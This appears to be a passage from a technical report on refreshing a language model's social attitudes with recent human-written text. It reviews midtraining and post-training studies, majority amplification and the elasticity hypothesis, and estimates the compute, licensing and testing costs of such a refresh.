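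The reverse experiment was less one-sided than the paper's main text implies. A model trained on documents about choosing the cheapest crew did so 92% of the time after neutral examples and 46% after training in which 2% of the examples favored the Charter. Baines and colleagues call this a reversal, but the model followed the Charter in only 38% of the decisions, so it still chose the cheapest crew more often. The control chose the cheapest crew 9% of the time under the same conditions. This was the only case they found in which midtraining strongly resisted conflicting examples.

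The change did not show in conversation. The model that now chose the cheapest crew could still answer questions about the Charter and recite its rules, and it claimed to prefer rules over profit about as often as the model trained on neutral examples.

### Rules that nobody demonstrated

Baines and colleagues also tested whether documents can teach behavior that the later examples leave out. The Charter has seven rules for choosing between crews. The researchers trained models on examples that always followed the Charter but depended on only five of the rules, then tested all seven. Models with and without the Charter documents did equally well on the five demonstrated rules. On the other two, the documents raised rule-following from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in Gemma 3 27B.

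Some of that gain came from documents containing worked examples of clerks applying the rules. In a related test on Gemma 3 12B with neutral examples, training on documents that described the Charter raised rule-following from 22% to 37%, and adding documents with worked examples raised it to 65%. Newspaper columns in a fresh corpus would be closer to the purely descriptive documents.

Reinforcement learning weakened the effect further. Baines and colleagues needed a model that could reason, so they added the weight change from training on Charter documents to the public assistant version of Gemma 4 26B. They then trained it with GRPO, a method that samples several answers to a question and reinforces the ones that score above the group's average. They report that the Charter documents raised rule-following by 34% after supervised examples and by 8% after GRPO without reasoning. The 34% is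 larger than the gap in their full results, which show 40% against 20% for the control. When the model reasoned first, it sometimes quoted the Charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew.

The graft therefore worked, though less well than midtraining did in the other models. After neutral examples, the Charter documents gave the grafted model a 20-point advantage in the full results, compared with 32 points for Gemma 3 27B and 53 for GLM-4.5-Air at the same dose. Differences between the models, rather than the method, could explain the gap.

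### Why the two results differ

The two experiments' results agree more than their conclusions suggest. Tice and colleagues tested for deception and power-seeking, which their post-training barely touched, since its safety examples covered toxic content and requests for dangerous information. In Baines and colleagues' experiment, the conflicting examples showed the same decision that the test measured. When the later examples were neutral, the effect of their documents also lasted, at 90% against 37%.

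The tests differ as well. Tice and colleagues asked models to choose between two written options, which is closer to the conversations where Baines and colleagues found no change than to the job where the change was large. Some of the persistence in the first experiment might disappear if the models were tested while carrying out a task.

The number of tokens explains little of the disagreement. Tice and colleagues got most of their effect with 500 million tokens, and Baines and colleagues got little protection from a billion. Reinforcement learning may explain more, because Tice and colleagues did not use it. But according to Baines and colleagues, OpenAI researchers found that midtraining effects tended to disappear during reasoning training, while Anthropic researchers found effects that lasted through reinforcement learning.

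A refresh probably falls between the two cases. Ordinary instruction data is not designed to contradict recent opinion, but some of it will. Tice and colleagues used 2.15 million conversations for supervised fine-tuning. If one in 10,000 of those conversations gave advice about flying, that would be 215 examples, more than the 164 that undid the Charter documents. If an older model wrote those answers, they could undo the refresh on that subject, whatever the rest of the data contains. But they would make up far less than 2% of the training, and nobody has tested whether so small a share is enough.

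### Which stage sets a model's stances

Instruction data can change a model's values even when the data isn't about values. Bhatia and colleagues trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models on two popular instruction datasets and classified the models' answers to value questions throughout training. The datasets were WildChat, which contains real conversations between people and chatbots, and Alpaca, which contains tasks that a language model wrote, such as requests for summaries or lists.

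On immigration, training Llama 3 3B on WildChat raised its average probability of giving a neutral answer by 0.38, and the model came close to its final level after 9% of the training steps. Training on Alpaca left neutral answers almost unchanged (+0.01) and raised support for immigration by 0.15. These shifts match the datasets. Of the examples that resembled the test questions, 72.3% were neutral in WildChat and 67% were supportive in Alpaca. The researchers think WildChat is so neutral because GPT-3.5, which wrote answers in it, tended to avoid taking sides.

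The choice of instruction data could hide the effect of a refresh. Suppose a refreshed base model disapproves of weekend flights more often than it did before, and developers then train it on WildChat. Most of its answers may become balanced discussions, with the opinions of 2026 showing only in which arguments it mentions.

Preference optimisation moved the models much less. Bhatia and colleagues tried three methods on two common preference datasets: DPO, SimPO (a variant that doesn't use a reference model) and PPO, which trains a separate model to score answers and uses its scores as rewards. They call the resulting changes minimal, which is fair compared with the supervised stage, but some of the changes would matter to a refresh. On climate change, training on one of the datasets raised support by 0.20 with PPO and 0.27 with SimPO, while the gap in the weekend-flights example was only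 0.09.

The datasets explain much of this stability, because the preferred and rejected answers usually took similar positions and differed in style and length. To test this, Bhatia and colleagues had a language model write pairs of answers that took opposite sides. When the preferred answers supported immigration, DPO raised the model's support by 0.53 and SimPO by 0.15, while PPO left it unchanged. PPO includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and DPO also uses a reference model. DPO strengthened stances the model already held more easily than it reversed them.

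### How post-training enlarges a majority

A model tuned on instruction data that contains the right opinions can still express them in the wrong proportions. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this with American survey questions. (The team overlaps with the one that compared models with successive waves of the World Values Survey.) They chose questions that majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, answered differently, and wrote 25 rewordings of each question. They then built 11 training sets in which the share of examples giving the first group's answer, p, ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

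After training, they counted how many of the model's answers matched each group's majority answer. The agreement score is

agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of matches with the first and second group. A score of 0.5 means that the model sides with both equally often. The amplification score shows how much further the model leans than its training data did:

amplification = agreement − p, if p is above 0.5
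amplification = p − agreement, if p is below 0.5

In a hypothetical example, 60% of the training examples give the Democrats' majority answer and 40% give the Republicans'. After training, the model answers 100 questions, matching the Democrats on 72, the Republicans on 18 and neither on 10. Its agreement score is 72 / (72 + 18) = 0.80, and its amplification score is 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20. Liu and colleagues found amplification in all three of their models and for all three pairs of groups on questions whose subject the training data covered.

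Always choosing the most likely answer would produce amplification by itself, so the researchers also scored the models' full probabilities and still found it. Amplification was much weaker when the models reasoned before answering. Among the training methods, it was weakest when training ended with GRPO and stronger when training ended with DPO or consisted only of supervised fine-tuning. On questions that the training data did not cover, the models still moved towards the larger group, but by less.

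Amplification would distort a refresh even if every example were recent. If 70% of the public now holds an opinion and the instruction data matches that share exactly, the assistant may still express the opinion well over 70% of the time. Minority views would then be rarer in its answers than in the population.

Liu and colleagues then tested how easily later training removes a preference, using 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. A second round of supervised fine-tuning brought all of them to equal agreement with both parties (0.5) when the new data contained between 40% and 60% Democratic answers. DPO on balanced data left the models close to where they had started, and the most partisan models needed data with a clear majority for the other side to reach 0.5. In some training sequences that included GRPO, no mixture of data brought the most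 partisan models to 0.5.

Supervised fine-tuning is therefore the best tool for a refresh, because it can move a model to a chosen mixture almost regardless of where the model started. It is also the greatest threat to one, since the instruction data could replace a refreshed attitude with whatever mixture it contains. However, Liu and colleagues created the original preferences by fine-tuning, and a preference learned from plain text might respond differently.

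The old preference also doesn't disappear completely when the answers change. Liu and colleagues scaled down the weight change from the last training stage and checked which answers flipped to the other party's. In models that a second stage had moved from Republican to Democratic answers, 59% flipped, compared with 1% in models that had favored Democratic answers at both stages. Two assistants with the same survey score can thus differ a good deal in how easily further training would move them.

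### The elasticity hypothesis

Ji and colleagues propose a general explanation for why late changes are fragile. They suggest that language models are elastic, meaning that after further training a model tends to return to the behavior it learned in pretraining, because pretraining used far more data than any later stage.

Their argument treats a language model as a program for compressing text, since a model that predicts a passage well can store it in fewer bits. A model of limited size that has to compress several datasets together does best by favoring the largest. Suppose it has compressed a large dataset and a small one, and a little new data is then added. Ji and colleagues derive that the fit to both gets worse, and that the loss of fit is inversely proportional to the size of the dataset:

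size of dataset × loss of fit ≈ the same for both datasets

They compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both, but the weaker spring, which here is the small dataset, stretches further.

The prediction is that later training would erase the effect of a small fresh corpus long before the model had noticeably forgotten anything else, and that its answers would drift back towards the old mixture of attitudes. If pretraining used 10 trillion tokens and the fresh corpus has 100 million, the old text is 100,000 times larger. Later training that worsened the fit to the old text by a negligible 0.000001 would then worsen the fit to the fresh text by about 0.1.

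There are good reasons not to take these numbers literally. The derivation assumes that the new data is much smaller than the small dataset, but ordinary post-training is far larger than a 100-million-token corpus. It also assumes that the model learns all the datasets together, but real training happens in order and favors recent text. The purpose-written documents that Tice and colleagues added at the end made up less than 0.1% of their model's training text, yet after post-training the model still chose unsafe options far less often than one without them, an effect that should have vanished if size alone decided the outcome.

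Ji and colleagues' experiments support a more modest version. The researchers fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of one kind, such as safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models trained on more examples of the first kind started out better but deteriorated faster, then leveled off. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models that had seen more pretraining text. Because the later data opposed the earlier training, the experiments show how quickly opposing data reverses a fine-tuned behavior, which is close to what Baines and colleagues found. They don't show that unrelated training reverses it.

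The compassion towards animals that Brazilek and Tidmarsh instilled with 5 million tokens faded during unrelated instruction tuning, as elasticity would predict. Together these results suggest that a small refresh fades quickly when later training opposes it, and perhaps slowly otherwise. They also suggest that persistence tests on small models overestimate persistence in large ones, so developers should repeat such tests at full size.

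### Instruction data has a date

Instruction tuning could undo a refresh, a problem that developers of models trained on historical text have already faced. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model, on 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913. Standard instruction tuning would have undone this work because its questions and answers come from living people or current models. The researchers argue that filtering out modern facts would not have been enough, because modern vocabulary and assumptions would remain. Asking a current model to imitate old prose has the same weakness.

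The TypewriterLM researchers therefore created the answers in the instruction data before the questions. They made each answer from a passage written before 1914, using only words from the passage and a short list of common words such as "the" and "this", so that no modern writer or model chose the content words. A program rejected any answer that broke this rule. Claude Opus then wrote questions to fit the first 1,000 answers, and people checked them. The researchers trained a copy of TypewriterLM to write questions for many more answers, which gave 287,860 pairs.

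The resulting assistants knew little about events after 1913. In a test on 1,168 such events, the version trained on the larger set showed some knowledge of 0.6%, compared with 0.4% for the base model. However, Luo and colleagues did not train a comparison model on modern instruction data, so they didn't measure how much damage their method prevented. They also acknowledge that modern social values could have leaked in undetected. The best direct evidence that answers carry their writer's attitudes is still Bhatia and colleagues' finding that WildChat made models neutral.

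Models are sensitive to the period a text's language comes from. When Luo and colleagues rewrote part of a common-sense test in the prose of around 1800, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40%, while the score of Qwen3 4B, a current model, fell from 66% to 54%.

Keeping the recent past out of a refreshed model may be harder than keeping the present out of TypewriterLM, because answers from 2023 don't look old. For example, an answer that treats every use of a chatbot in schoolwork as cheating expresses a dated view in current English. A dataset's release date is also a poor guide to the age of its contents, since a dataset released in 2026 may contain answers that a 2023 model wrote. Luo and colleagues found a similar problem in their own corpus, where they traced two leaks, about events in 1918 and 1964, to periodicals whose catalog entries gave the year the series began.

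Data that contains no opinions can still pass on old attitudes. Liu and colleagues had models with strong partisan preferences answer 5,000 questions from each of three sources, covering common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics, then trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models moved towards the preferences of the model that wrote their training answers, including on survey questions that model had not been trained on. The partisan models were deliberately extreme, so an ordinary older assistant would probably pass on less. Still, removing opinions from instruction data may not remove the influence of the model that wrote it.

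### What the post-training data must look like

Developers should first find the training examples relevant to the subjects they want to refresh. Bhatia and colleagues did this by converting test questions and training examples into vectors that represent their meaning, keeping the close matches and having a language model classify their stances. Even a few hundred matches among millions of conversations are worth checking by hand, given the effect 164 examples had on the Charter. Developers should delete or replace any matches that express older attitudes.

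Developers can get replacement answers from the fresh corpus itself. Following Luo and colleagues, they could take a paragraph from a verified 2026 column and have a model write the question it answers. The opinion and wording would stay human, and the pair would show an assistant expressing a current attitude. These pairs should be a small part of the instruction data because columnists don't write like assistants. When developers need machine-written answers, including answers to math questions, the refreshed model, not an older assistant, should write them.

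The replacement answers should cover every side of a question, starting from the proportions in current surveys. Developers then need a pilot run to measure how much the model amplifies the majority view. If data in which 70% of the answers favor one side produces a model that favors it 80% of the time, they should try 60% and measure again. Having the model reason before it answers should reduce the correction needed. Developers also have to decide how often the assistant should take a side, because data as neutral as WildChat would hide a successful refresh, while data as supportive as Alpaca would exaggerate its effect.

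In preference data, both answers in a pair should take the same position on the refreshed subjects, so that the comparison rewards clarity or accuracy rather than stance. Reinforcement learning tasks need a similar check, since a reward that looks neutral can still favor one motive over another, as it did in the trading voyages. Developers should measure the model's stances after every stage and include tasks in which it gives advice or makes a choice, because questions about its opinions may miss a change in its behavior.

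If these precautions require the instruction data to contain current attitudes in the right proportions, that data might produce those attitudes in the model without any fresh corpus. In Baines and colleagues' experiment, the documents helped only with rules that the examples did not demonstrate. A refresh is likewise most useful on the many subjects that instruction writers did not think to include.

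Developers can test whether the fresh corpus has a lasting effect by dividing the refreshed subjects in two. They put current answers about one half into the instruction data and remove every example about the other half. The refreshed model and the old-text control then go through the same post-training. If the refreshed model is closer to public opinion on the omitted subjects, the effect of the corpus survived post-training. If it isn't, updating the instruction data would have been enough.

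## How much data and compute a refresh needs

Even a refresh that survives post-training has to be affordable, because attitudes keep changing and developers will want to repeat it. Published experiments have not established how much text is needed. The smallest used about 3,000 tokens, while a single monthly web crawl contains up to 500 billion.

### The doses on one scale

| Tokens | What the text was for | Researchers |
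|---|---|---|
| About 3,000 | 100 short passages in one style, shifting a 1B model's preferences | Brazilek and Dunn |
| Up to 36,000 | 80 written answers on sensitive subjects, for GPT-3 | Solaiman and Dennison |
| About 5 million | One value in an 8B model | Brazilek and Tidmarsh |
| 1 to 5 million | One new factual claim in a 70B model | Slocum and colleagues |
| 1 million to 1 billion (190 million in the main runs) | One set of rules in models of 12B to 110B | Baines and colleagues |
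| 100 to 500 billion | One monthly crawl of English web pages | Li and colleagues |

The answers that changed GPT-3's behavior probably brought out attitudes it already had, whereas teaching a single new claim took millions of tokens. The amount of data a model needs therefore depends on what it already knows.

The effect of model size is less predictable, and a smaller model doesn't necessarily need less text. Baines and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model, Gemma 3 4B, on 1, 5 and 50 million tokens of midtraining documents, and none of these amounts changed its behavior.

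In another experiment they increased the dose in proportion to model size. They invented a programming language, "Python 4", with odd rules such as ending every line with two semicolons, and generated documents about it. A 12B model got 5.4 million tokens of these documents and a 110B model got 49.5 million, with four passes over the text and an equal amount of replay. They then fine-tuned the models on examples that demonstrated four of the rules and left out four others. During that fine-tuning, models of every size became less likely to follow the omitted rules, despite the larger doses for larger models.

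### Converting to ordinary text

All the doses between 3,000 and 1 billion tokens in the table consist of text that researchers chose or generated for one purpose. Ordinary text contains much less that is relevant to any one question, so a developer needs more of it:

ordinary tokens = relevant tokens / share of the text that is relevant

If 2% of a newspaper's text concerns the subject, getting 5 million relevant tokens requires 250 million tokens of the newspaper. The 2% is an assumption, and halving it would double the total.

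| Relevant share | Ordinary tokens needed for 5 million relevant ones |
|---|---|
| 20%, after selecting articles by subject | 25 million |
| 2%, a broad subject in a newspaper | 250 million |
| 0.5%, the weekend-flights example | 1 billion |
| 0.1%, a narrow subject | 5 billion |

These figures are still too low because they are based on purpose-written documents, which all argue for the same side. In the weekend-flights example, each sentence of balanced text initially moves the model only about a seventh as much, so matching the initial effect of 5 million one-sided tokens would take about 34 million relevant tokens of balanced text. If 2% of ordinary text is relevant, that means training on 1.7 billion tokens. The effect also weakens as the model approaches the public's position.

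However, the 5 million token figure comes from one experiment, and fewer tokens might have worked. Ordinary text also covers many subjects at once, so one collection of newspapers can update a model on 20 subjects. Instilling 20 values with purpose-written text would take 20 separate sets of documents, or 100 million tokens in total.

Text that makes up a very small share of the training data seems to have no effect. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes continual pretraining runs of about 210 million tokens in which researchers altered part of the text. Altering 0.001% of it, or about 2,100 tokens, generally made no measurable difference to the model's behavior. Altering 5%, or about 10 million tokens, slightly raised the loss on validation text. In a mixture of a billion fresh tokens and a billion replay tokens, recent documents about flying would make up about 0.25%. That is far above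 0.001%, but the results don't show whether it is enough to change an attitude.

The supply of text may be the tighter limit. The newspapers that Russell and colleagues collected publish about 590 million tokens a year, so 1.7 billion tokens would take nearly three years to accumulate, and by then the oldest articles would no longer be recent. Selecting articles by subject reduces the text that developers have to license and train on, but to get more relevant text they need more sources, such as interviews on the chosen subjects.

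### The compute formula

The usual estimate of the arithmetic in a training run is

operations = 6 × N × T

where N is the number of active parameters (the weights that the model uses for each token) and T is the number of tokens it trains on. *MoRE* (2026) breaks down the 6. For each token, the model multiplies an incoming number by each weight and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations. Training then works backwards to calculate how the loss depends on the incoming numbers (two more) and on the weights (another two).

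A dense model uses all its weights for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them. GLM-4.5-Air, for example, has 110.5 billion weights but uses 12 billion per token, so training it takes about as much compute per token as training a dense 12B model. The formula slightly underestimates the compute for mixture-of-experts models, because *MoRE* counts 14 operations instead of 6 for each weight in the router, the part that assigns tokens to groups of weights.

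A refresh might, for example, make one pass over a billion fresh tokens and a billion replay tokens. An H100, a graphics processor (GPU) that developers commonly rent for training, can in theory perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Real training runs might achieve 40% of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴.

| | 8B dense model | Model with 49 billion active parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 2 billion | 2 billion |
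| Operations | 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10⁹) ≈ 1 × 10²⁰ | 6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10⁹) ≈ 6 × 10²⁰ |
| GPU-hours | About 67 | About 410 |

Five passes would take five times as long as one. A penalty for departing from a frozen copy of the model adds about a third to the compute, because the frozen copy has to process every token too. A developer must also rent enough GPUs at once to hold the model in memory, which the number of GPU-hours doesn't show. A mixture-of-experts model needs memory for all its weights, including the ones it isn't using.

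A published run of similar size shows that these amounts are practical. *OptiMer* (2026) continued the pretraining of Gemma 3 27B for one pass over a billion tokens, in 2,000 updates of about 524,000 tokens each. The run used eight H200s, which are as fast as H100s but have more memory. The formula gives an estimate of about 113 GPU-hours, or 14 hours on all eight.

### What the GPUs cost

The price of renting an H100 GPU varies with the type of contract. The implied price was $2.95 an hour on 28 November 2026 (EconoTimes, *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*, 2026). In mid-October, completed rentals averaged $2.74 an hour and the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). Large cloud companies charge more. AWS, for example, lists reserved H100s at $5.19 an hour in Atlanta (*Amazon EC2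 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*).

At $2.95, the training pass costs about $200 for the 8B model and $1,200 for the larger one. At the AWS price it costs about $350 and $2,100.

GPU rental prices rose during 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures showing that rents had risen 35% since January for H100s and 160% for H200s. An H200 now rents for $6.88 an hour, so a developer whose model fits on H100s can save more than half by using them. But even if every price doubled, the training pass would still be a small expense.

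*UberWeb* (2026) applies the same formula to published token counts and gets 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations for pretraining Qwen3 8B on 36 trillion tokens, 18,000 times the compute needed to refresh an 8B model. That pretraining would take about 1.2 million GPU-hours, or $3.5 million at $2.95 per GPU-hour. The figure for Trinity Large, a mixture-of-experts model with 13 billion active parameters, is 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

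The largest commercial runs cost far more. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) cites estimates of tens of millions of dollars for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, and states that the cost of the most advanced models doubles every nine months. If that rate held from GPT-4's release in March 2023, training one of the most advanced models in late 2026 would cost nearly 30 times as much as training GPT-4 did.

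### What the text costs

Kandpal and Raffel estimated the cost of paying people to write the training data of 64 language models from scratch. They kept the estimate low by assuming that people write 30 words a minute without pausing to think and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. For every model, the text would still have cost at least ten times as much as the training. For GPT-4, it would have cost about 300 times as much.

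They compare their rate with the actual cost of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Their method values its 40 million words at $85,560, while the publisher spent $32 million on the 15th edition, not counting printing. The table converts both rates to tokens and adds the two rates used earlier for commissioned essays and interviews.

| Source of text | Cost per million tokens | Cost per billion tokens |
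|---|---|---|
| Continuous typing at $3.85 an hour | $1,600 | $1.6 million |
| Interviews, speakers' time only, at $20 an hour | $1,700 | $1.7 million |
| Essays, at $20 an hour and 500 words an hour | $30,000 | $30 million |
| Encyclopedia articles | $600,000 | $600 million |

The first row is only a lower limit, because typing without thinking would not produce opinions worth training on. Interviews are the cheapest realistic way to commission new text, although interviewers and transcription cost extra. Commissioning a billion tokens of essays would cost about 150,000 times as much as the training pass on the 8B model.

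Licensing existing articles should cost much less than commissioning new ones, because the publisher has already paid the writers and can sell the same text to several developers. Kandpal and Raffel note that publishers including Reuters, *The Atlantic* and Vox Media have signed licensing agreements with AI companies. If a publisher charged a twentieth of the essay rate, a billion tokens would cost $1.5 million. That fraction is a guess, and quotes from publishers would give a better estimate.

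The length of the licence matters as well as its price. Li and colleagues point out that replay becomes harder when old data expires and developers have to remove it. A developer whose licence lasts one year could train on the articles once but couldn't replay them in the next refresh.

Some recent human-written text, such as parliamentary debates, is free, but there isn't much of it. Public-domain collections are far larger, but much of their text is too old for a refresh.

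### Checking, repeating and testing

An open detector can check a million documents in less than half a day. Having people spend five minutes on each document at $20 an hour would cost about $1.7 million. They would often need longer because, as Kandpal and Raffel note, most web pages carry no machine-readable record of their author. Checking publications instead of individual documents makes more sense. Spending two hours on the AI policy and past articles of each of the 1,528 newspapers in Russell and colleagues' collection would cost about $61,000 at the same rate.

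Repeating post-training costs far more than the refresh itself. One published count puts post-training for Olmo 3 7B at 45 billion tokens. If the 8B model needs the same amount, the formula gives 1,500 GPU-hours, or about $4,400. If the larger model needs 330 billion tokens of supervised fine-tuning, the same amount as the largest K2 model, the cost is about $199,000, or 165 times the cost of its training pass.

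Researchers often cut post-training to save money. Baines and colleagues used 100 million tokens of instruction tuning, which they describe as 10% of the full Olmo 3 pipeline. That implies a full pipeline of about 1 billion tokens rather than 45 billion, so the two counts probably include different stages. Developers are better off using their own post-training figures, because the amount of post-training can change the compute budget more than any choice about the fresh corpus.

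Reinforcement learning needs a separate calculation. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts the compute for three steps: generating the sampled answers, calculating their probabilities under a reference model, and updating the model. The first two steps need only the forward calculation, which takes two operations per weight for each token, and the update takes six, for a total of about ten. With 100,000 prompts, eight answers each and 5,000 tokens per answer, the 8B model would need about 220 GPU-hours. The real figure would be higher, because GPUs work less efficiently when they generate text one token at a time.

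Control runs multiply these costs. Training the refreshed model, the old-text control and the machine-text control three times each, with full post-training every time, would cost about $42,000 for the 8B model and $1.8 million for the larger one. Many experiments skip the repeats for this reason. Baines and colleagues trained only one model in most conditions, citing the time and compute that more would take. Developers of large models could run the full set of controls on a small model and repeat only the refreshed model and the old-text control at full size.

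The old-text control also needs articles from the same publications, which can double the licensing cost. Developers could license a smaller archive and match it with an equally small sample of recent text, but the experiment would then test a smaller refresh than the one they plan to run.

A refresh also needs safety testing, because even harmless fine-tuning data can weaken an assistant's safety training. The cost of testing depends mostly on staff time and hardly at all on the number of fresh tokens. Five people working for four weeks at $100 an hour would cost $80,000, and outside testers would add to that. The table lists these estimates for a refresh with a billion fresh tokens.

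| Expense | 8B model | Model with 49 billion active parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One training pass | $200 | $1,200 |
| Nine full runs, including the refreshed model and controls | $42,000 | $1.8 million |
| Fresh text, at the guessed licence price | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Old text for the control, at the same price | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Checking 1,528 publications | $61,000 | $61,000 |
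| Safety re-testing, staff only | $80,000 | $80,000 |

Generating and scoring survey answers adds little compute. At 7,800 answers per model and 300 tokens per answer, ten models would produce about 23 million tokens.

### Three budgets

The two main alternatives to a small refresh on verified text are continuing pretraining on a full recent web crawl and retraining the model from scratch with newer data. Li and colleagues collected 29 trillion tokens from 114 monthly crawls, an average of about 250 billion a month. The table uses that average, equal amounts of new text and replay, and a price of $2.95 per GPU-hour.

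| | Small refresh | Full recent crawl | Retraining from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| New text | 1 billion tokens | 250 billion tokens | 15 trillion tokens, old and new |
| Replay | 1 billion tokens | 250 billion tokens | None |
| Training, 8B model | $200 | $49,000 | $1.5 million |
| Training, 49 billion active parameters | $1,200 | $300,000 | $9 million |
| Training and one round of post-training, 49 billion active parameters | $200,000 | $500,000 | $9.2 million |
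| Evidence that people wrote the new text | Sources that developers have checked | Detector scores at best | Detector scores at best |
| Plausible frequency | Every two or three years | Several times a year | Every year or two |

For the larger model, the small refresh is 250 times cheaper than the crawl, counting only the training pass. With post-training included, it is only 2.5 times cheaper, and a $1.5 million licence would make it more expensive than the crawl. Saving on compute is therefore a weak reason to prefer a small corpus, and the better reason is that developers can check where the text came from.

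Getting the same assurance of human authorship for a crawl would be too expensive. Paying people to write 250 billion tokens would cost $400 million even at the $3.85 wage. Filtering helps, but the earlier estimates still left 2% to 23% machine text among new English articles. A monthly crawl also contains many old pages, so 250 billion tokens crawled in October 2026 would include far fewer than 250 billion tokens written that year. A crawl is still the better choice for facts, programming manuals and general knowledge. Li and colleagues' continual runs used 2.6 times fewer tokens than retraining every two years.

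The frequencies in the table are judgements. Compute would allow a small refresh every week, but the newspapers would need about 20 months to publish a billion tokens of verified text. Attitudes also change slowly. If approval of weekend flights fell by 8 points in four years, the average change between yearly refreshes would be 2 points, and the 196-question test described earlier can only detect average effects of about 3 points or more. Waiting two or three years would give developers a change large enough to measure.

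Because the training pass takes so little compute, developers can start each refresh from the original base model instead of the previously refreshed one, and train it on all the verified text since its cutoff. This would stop forgetting from accumulating across refreshes, provided the licences allow developers to keep the older articles.

Developers should check whether a cheaper method works before paying for the data and compute. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) proposes continued pretraining only as a last resort, when tests show that no cheaper intervention has changed the value in question. Its procedure also keeps documents close to the target value and reduces the number that support the opposite one, which doesn't suit a value refresh. New instruction data is the obvious cheaper method to try, because it could save the licence fee.

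### What developers disclose about updates

Developers publish little about how they update training data between releases. According to Kandpal and Raffel, most disclose the size but not the content of their training data. Li and colleagues describe the usual practice as training each model from scratch on many or all available crawls together. The K2 Team gives an unusually detailed account of every training stage.

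Cutoff dates give some indirect evidence. A newer model version doesn't always include newer text. Meta's model cards list December 2023 as the cutoff for both Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, and Llama 3.3, released that December. In January 2025, OpenAI announced in its release notes that an update to GPT-4o had moved the model's cutoff from November 2023 to June 2024, without changing its name. OpenAI did not explain how much text it had added, whether it had repeated post-training, or whether the model's answers to questions of judgement had changed.

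The same secrecy limits research on midtraining. Baines and colleagues built their experiments from public descriptions and expect that leading companies have more effective methods. So a company could already be running something like a value refresh without outsiders knowing. Outsiders could check a refresh if the developer published the old and new cutoff dates, the number and sources of the fresh tokens, the amount of replay, and the survey results for the old-text control.
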